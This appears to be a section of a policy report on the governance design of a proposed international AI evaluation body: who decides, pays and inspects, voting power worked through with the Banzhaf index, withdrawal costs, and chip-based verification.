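Companies also influence the rules that might make access compulsory. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 by advocacy, 10 by capturing academic research and 9 by managing information. The experts worried mainly that this would lead to weak regulation or none. The interviews are evidence of what informed people believed, but they cannot show how policy would have turned out without the companies' influence.

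In June 2023 *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before. The paper argued that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk. The final AI Act did not treat such models as inherently high-risk, but other companies and several governments had wanted the same outcome, so it is uncertain how much OpenAI contributed to it.

*Bias Baked In* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the committee that drafts technical standards for the AI Act. A company that meets official standards is generally presumed to comply with the law. Of the committee's 143 members, 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. As with the delegates to the International Maritime Organization, these figures show who took part but don't measure what they achieved.

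The group's other report, *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), written with the German organisation LobbyControl, drew on interviews and documents about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers attended special workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while most of the nearly one thousand other participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments. The final code, published in July 2025, still requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The companies' better access evidently did not let them remove the requirement, though it may have helped them obtain the exemptions. The second exemption also gives developers little reason to want more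 qualified evaluators.

### What an international evaluator would inherit

An international body that relied on voluntary access would have to negotiate with each developer separately, as METR and Apollo do, and would probably get different terms from each. Its results would then be hard to compare and could penalise openness. Suppose two models each have 20 dangerous weaknesses. One developer gives the body six weeks with an unfiltered version of its model, plus internal records, and the body finds 15. The other allows one week with the filtered version, and the body finds four. The more cooperative developer appears to have the more dangerous model, so it has a reason to offer less access next time. The body could publish its terms of access beside each result, but many readers would look only at the totals.

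An international evaluator would also raise security concerns that American evaluators mostly avoid. A developer that hesitates to show its secrets to six METR employees is likely to worry more about an international team, which might include citizens of rival powers. The developer's government might also intervene, as Washington reportedly did when Britain wanted to test American models.

Assigning evaluators by lottery and paying them from a common pool, which worked for factory audits in Gujarat, would do little to reduce AI evaluators' dependence on companies for access. METR already takes no company money, and it still weighed its relationships with companies when deciding what to publish. An international body with a guaranteed budget could withstand losing a developer's goodwill more easily than a nonprofit can, and a developer's refusal to cooperate with it would attract more attention.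 But the body would still need that developer's permission to test the next model.

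## Proposed designs for an AI body, tested against the evidence

An international evaluator would depend less on developers' goodwill if governments required developers to cooperate, or if the evaluator had some control over their chips. Researchers have proposed several such bodies, but most of the proposals describe what the body would do in much more detail than who would control it.

### Who would run the proposed bodies

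*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave national regulators to oversee companies. To earn a certificate, a state might have to license large training runs, the companies behind them and the data centres they use, and show that it enforced its rules. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and ban chip sales to those states. They might have to enforce these bans to keep their own certificates. Trade secrets would mostly stay within each country, although a small state could ask the organization to inspect companies on its behalf.

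Under the proposal, some board seats might go to the states most advanced in AI at the time, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves seats for states advanced in nuclear technology. But the proposal's section on governance does not specify a voting rule or a source of funding. It also leaves open whether the organization would be a UN agency, a private nonprofit or a partnership between governments and companies. Two of the twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft. Another was Ranjit Lall, whose research suggests that founders cannot reliably secure autonomy through this kind of design.

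Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, links inspection to the supply of chips. His International AI Agency would set common safety standards and monitor companies and data centres, remotely at first and perhaps later through visits. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the standards. Belfield expects the members to be the United States and its allies, without China. He describes how the agency could grow out of the existing AI safety institutes, but he does not describe its board, voting, appointments or budget. This is a serious gap, because whoever ruled that a state had broken the standards would also decide whether it could buy those chips.

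The most detailed governance clauses are in a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Like *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it would halt dangerous AI development worldwide. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. Both members must agree to these decisions, and either can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the treaty day to day. In an emergency, the Director-General can tighten the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council can invite other states to join its debates, but they have no vote.

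A joint laboratory would build advanced AI itself. The usual model is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote in the council that appoints the director and approves the budget. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that a consortium be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and large companies. He considers several voting rules, but expects the American government to make the decisions and only consult the others, because any vote would risk deadlock or an American defeat. He suggests that the International AI Agency could oversee the laboratory, but the agency would then be inspecting a project run by its most powerful member.

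| Design | Who decides | Who appoints | Who pays | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization | A board of states, experts and civil society | The governing body elects staff for limited terms | Not settled | The organization audits states, which inspect companies |
| International AI Agency | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The agency |
| US–China treaty | The two powers, each with a veto | The two powers together | Council members | American and Chinese inspectors, with the technical body |
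| US-led laboratory | The American government | Not specified | Members and companies | Possibly the International AI Agency |

The 2026 proposals are mostly vaguer. António Guterres's framework and the Finnish-Norwegian call leave these questions open. The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai has clauses on voting, funding and withdrawal, but apparently no right to conduct inspections.

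### A veto for the accused

Scher and colleagues model their surprise inspections on the chemical weapons treaty, under which an inspection goes ahead unless it is overridden. Their inspections would instead need the consent of both the United States and China, with no exception for a council member that is itself the suspect. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own hidden data centres.

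The draft relies instead on each power watching the other. American and Chinese inspectors would both be present at any site where a developer wanted to do a run between the two limits, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Each government would also keep gathering its own intelligence, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues think neither power would be satisfied with anyone else's analysis, and they are probably right.

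Other countries would have more to worry about. The UN's first inspection commission in Iraq lost its independence partly because governments used its work for spying, whereas this treaty would openly give inspectors' findings to two governments. It would also let members attack AI hardware as a last resort if there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligent system. A third country might reasonably fear that its declaration of data centres would also be used to choose targets.

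### How much power votes give

Founders could avoid a two-member council by giving every state votes in proportion to its computing power. This would give states a reason to declare their chips, but also to overstate how many they have. A state's share of the votes can also be very different from its influence over decisions. If four members have 70, 15, 10 and 5 votes, and a decision needs more than 50, the first member decides everything alone and the other three have no influence.

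Now suppose that members A, B, C and D have 40, 25, 20 and 15 votes, and a decision needs at least 67. A cannot decide alone, but the others have only 60 votes between them, so A has a veto. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power by counting. For every group with enough votes to win, it counts the members whose departure would make the group lose. A member is critical in those groups, and its index is

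(times the member is critical) / (times all members are critical, added together).

| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 85 | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 75 | A, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A |

A is critical four times out of ten, so its index is 40 per cent. The others are critical twice each, so each has an index of 20 per cent. D has as much power as B, despite having ten fewer votes.

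Lowering the quota to 60 removes A's veto, because B, C and D can now win together. But A can now also win with only B or only C. Across the seven winning groups, a member is critical twelve times in total, with A critical five times, B and C three times each, and D once. A's index rises slightly, to 42 per cent, and D's falls to 8 per cent. The index combines the power to block decisions with the power to pass them, so founders who mainly fear obstruction should assess the veto separately. It also treats every group as equally likely, although allies usually vote together.

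The real distribution is closer to the first example. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15 per cent. With votes in those proportions, the United States would decide alone at any quota up to 75 per cent. Between 75 and 85 per cent, it would need a partner but keep a veto. Above 85 per cent, China would have a veto too, much as in the council that Scher and colleagues propose. Requiring a majority of states as well as a majority of computing power would stop the United States from deciding alone, but it could still block decisions.

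These estimates date from early 2025, and the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power, so the Chinese share in particular is uncertain. They also show where the supercomputers are, not who owns them. Votes based on these estimates would give the Netherlands very little weight, although a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

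### Seats, overrides and appointments

Reserving board seats for the leading AI states would probably make them more willing to join, but would also help them protect themselves. Comparisons of the same country with and without a World Bank seat support the second prediction fairly well, though nobody has measured how a seat affects inspections. Refusing those states seats could do serious harm if they stayed out altogether. It may be better to keep the board out of decisions on individual cases, as the lending formula at the Bank's fund for the poorest countries seems to have done.

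Seats reserved for the most advanced states "at the time" may also change hands less often than the wording implies, because the same states usually keep such seats at the IAEA. A published measure of AI capability would leave the board less discretion, but states would argue about the measure.

An inspection that goes ahead unless members vote to stop it should be harder to block than one that needs their approval. There is little evidence from practice, though, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. One drawback is that a mistaken inspection is also harder to stop.

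The same choice arises whenever technical limits need to change. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has single-handedly blocked updates to its control lists. Consensus could be even more damaging in AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a run that once needed 10²⁴ calculations would need

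10²⁴ / 3^4.2 ≈ 10²²,

and a developer could carry it out without approval. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting the research behind such progress. If the restrictions failed, however, either council member could refuse to lower the limits. A rule that lowered them every year unless members voted otherwise would be harder to obstruct, but might also restrict harmless work.

The prediction about appointments is that requiring unanimity will let opponents empty the posts. There are only two clear examples, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body and the southern African tribunal. Under the draft treaty, either power could leave the technical body without a head or a new budget, because the governance article provides for neither an acting head nor a default budget. Founders could carry over the previous year's budget and keep the head in office until a successor arrived.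 A deputy would take over after about a year, so that the head's supporters couldn't block successors indefinitely.

The design by Scher and colleagues protects the Director-General from dismissal by the United States or China alone, since recall needs the consent of both. Under such a rule, the United States would have needed China's support to remove José Bustani from the chemical weapons organisation. But a Director-General who wanted a second term would have to please both governments. A single, longer term would remove this pressure, though there is only modest evidence from judges that this changes decisions.

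### Money and staff

A compulsory levy should stop contributors from choosing the body's work, and the World Health Organization's experience with earmarked money supports this quite well. There is less reason to think a levy makes a body strong, since the European coal and steel authority had its own levy and still could not impose quotas in 1959.

Chips would be fairly easy to tax because, as Belfield points out, many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies. If members' companies sold 300 billion dollars' worth of AI chips a year, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise 300 million dollars. However, the few governments that collected the levy could withhold it, and the body's income would grow with an industry that it might need to slow down. A fixed charge per data centre would have a similar drawback. The draft treaty has no levy, and only council members pay. If the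 United States and China shared the cost equally, either could halve the budget by not paying.

Permanent employees would probably be less loyal to their home governments than experts on loan. The main support for this prediction is the contrast between the two UN inspection commissions in Iraq, which also differed in other ways. Permanent staff take time to recruit, and the best AI specialists may not want to leave their companies. Trager and colleagues suggest that the governing body could elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. Quotas would bring in people from more countries, but members could trade their votes in these elections, and staff who could seek re-election would have a reason to please the members.

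### Access, lotteries and publication

Guaranteed access is probably the most valuable of these features. The IAEA's record in Iraq and the British institute's temporary loss of early access to American models both support this, although two cases are limited evidence. But broad access lets more people learn secrets, which makes states and companies less willing to accept it.

The International AI Organization would have weak access to companies in the leading states, because it would learn about them mainly through national regulators. One of Trager and colleagues' models for it is the International Maritime Organization, which has the same problem with lenient flag states.

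Choosing evaluators by lottery is supported by the clearest evidence, but the Gujarat trial tested the lottery only alongside other changes, and AI has far fewer companies to inspect. The draft treaty gives a state under challenge inspection a say in who inspects it. A compromise would be to let each side strike a few names from a long list and then draw inspectors at random from the rest. Some inspectors chosen this way would know the site's technology less well than hand-picked ones.

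Publication should make interference easier to notice, but the evidence that it would prevent interference is weak. UNESCO publishes its experts' advice on World Heritage sites, yet the World Heritage Committee still often departs from that advice. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which lets the company redact secrets but not veto findings, is a reasonable model for an AI body, though it is too new to have produced much evidence. Publishing the overall finding at once and the technical details later would reduce the risk of helping attackers.

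### Making it costly to leave

Members are likely to be less willing to leave a body if they would lose something valuable by leaving. Comparing the European Union's court, which members would lose a great deal by leaving, with the World Health Organization, which the United States left with its dues unpaid, supports this prediction. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two bodies differ in almost every other respect.

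The proposed penalties would affect members very unequally. A country that imports chips would lose its supply by leaving the agreement Belfield proposes, but the United States designs most of the chips and would lose much less. Its departure would also hurt the remaining members. Trager and colleagues warn that a key state's departure from their proposed organization could set off a chain of reactions that weakened or ended the agreement.

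A treaty could require long notice before a state withdraws and keep chips bought under the agreement open to inspection afterwards. The other members would then have time to respond before the departing state could use its chips freely. But states that thought they might want to leave would be slower to join, and a government that had decided to leave might ignore the notice period.

### Chips that report on themselves

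Some designers hope to depend less on states by building verification into the chips. A server could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Moving a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds to the reply time. Belfield gives a few microseconds, which seems to be an error. A late reply is only weak evidence that the chip has moved, because the network may be slow.

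Belfield also describes chips that would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a signed digital certificate. Under another scheme, several parties would each hold a key, and a large training run could begin only once all of them had approved it.

Inspectors could then physically check whether anyone had tampered with these features. Belfield suggests inspecting randomly chosen chips or racks. If an owner had tampered with 10 of the 1,000 racks in a data centre, a random check of 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and a check of 200 nearly 90 per cent. Because the selection is random, neither the owner nor the inspectors' governments could steer the check away from the suspicious racks.

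Inspectors would not have to find every chip, because the draft treaty lets owners keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take about four years to reach the banned 10²⁴ calculations. An owner could still try to link many small clusters, so the draft also restricts research on training across scattered sites.

All this would make a body less dependent on honest reports, but the body would still need permission to enter, at least at first. Scher and colleagues consider remote methods immature and point out that owners could refuse to update the software on their chips. They therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access, which a government can deny.

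The certificates also require a decision about who holds the keys and how many holders must sign. If a chip needs all five keyholders to sign, each has a veto, whereas if it needs any three, three can act against the other two. These thresholds work like override rules, although a chip would apply them more strictly than diplomats would. A state could also block the appointment of the official who signs. If chips stop when nobody signs, this could cripple other countries' data centres, and if they keep running, it could let the state escape control. Stopping by default would at least give members a strong reason to keep the post filled.

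Control over the hardware is harder to divide. The companies that design the chips could leave a hidden weakness in them, and their home government could order them to. China would have good reason to distrust a system built into American chips, and American officials would likewise distrust one built into Chinese chips. Each side could inspect the other's designs and take apart randomly chosen chips, but that would again require access. Technical verification is therefore useful against false declarations but much weaker against a government that controls the manufacturer, the keys or access to the site.

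### Why the largest powers might refuse

The more these protections free a body from its members, the less attractive it becomes to a state used to getting its way. The American government already rejects international control of AI. In the exit model, a dominant state leaves once expert staff stop adjusting to its wishes. Belfield does not expect the United States to accept a vote it could lose, even among allies. An AI body may have to choose between independence and the membership of the states it most needs to inspect.

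One reply is to limit what the treaty covers. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted very intrusive inspection in their first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), but only of particular weapons. Wasil and colleagues describe how each side could keep inspectors around the clock at certain facilities of the other to check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. An AI treaty could similarly cover only declared data centres and the size of training runs. It would miss dangers from small models or new methods, but it would leave most decisions about AI to national governments.

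START also supports the case for mutual inspection, because neither power had to trust an international staff. But a dispute that has little to do with a treaty can stop such inspections, as happened under START's successor, New START. Inspections paused during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would respect the limits on nuclear weapons, but neither could send inspectors to check. International inspectors might have stayed longer, though Iran's treatment of the IAEA gives only limited grounds for hope.

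Trade benefits might win over states that promises and inspections would not. Trager and colleagues cite *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to work. Access to chips or markets would probably attract most importing countries. It would appeal less to the United States, which already has the chips, and to China, which is trying to build its own supply. Some of America's allies have leverage because they make essential parts of the chips or the machines that produce them. But Belfield doubts they would use that leverage against the United States while they depend on it for defence.

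Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a smaller group and letting others join later. That would give importing countries some common standards and a stronger negotiating position, but it would not let them inspect an American or Chinese data centre.

The objection is therefore very strong against a body that could stop an American training run over Washington's protests, but weaker against one that only checks whether the two powers are keeping a promise they have already made to each other. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligent AI to agree to halt its development. They expect this to change if leaders come to share their view of the danger. A government that shared it might accept inspections it would otherwise refuse, but would probably still want its own people among the inspectors.
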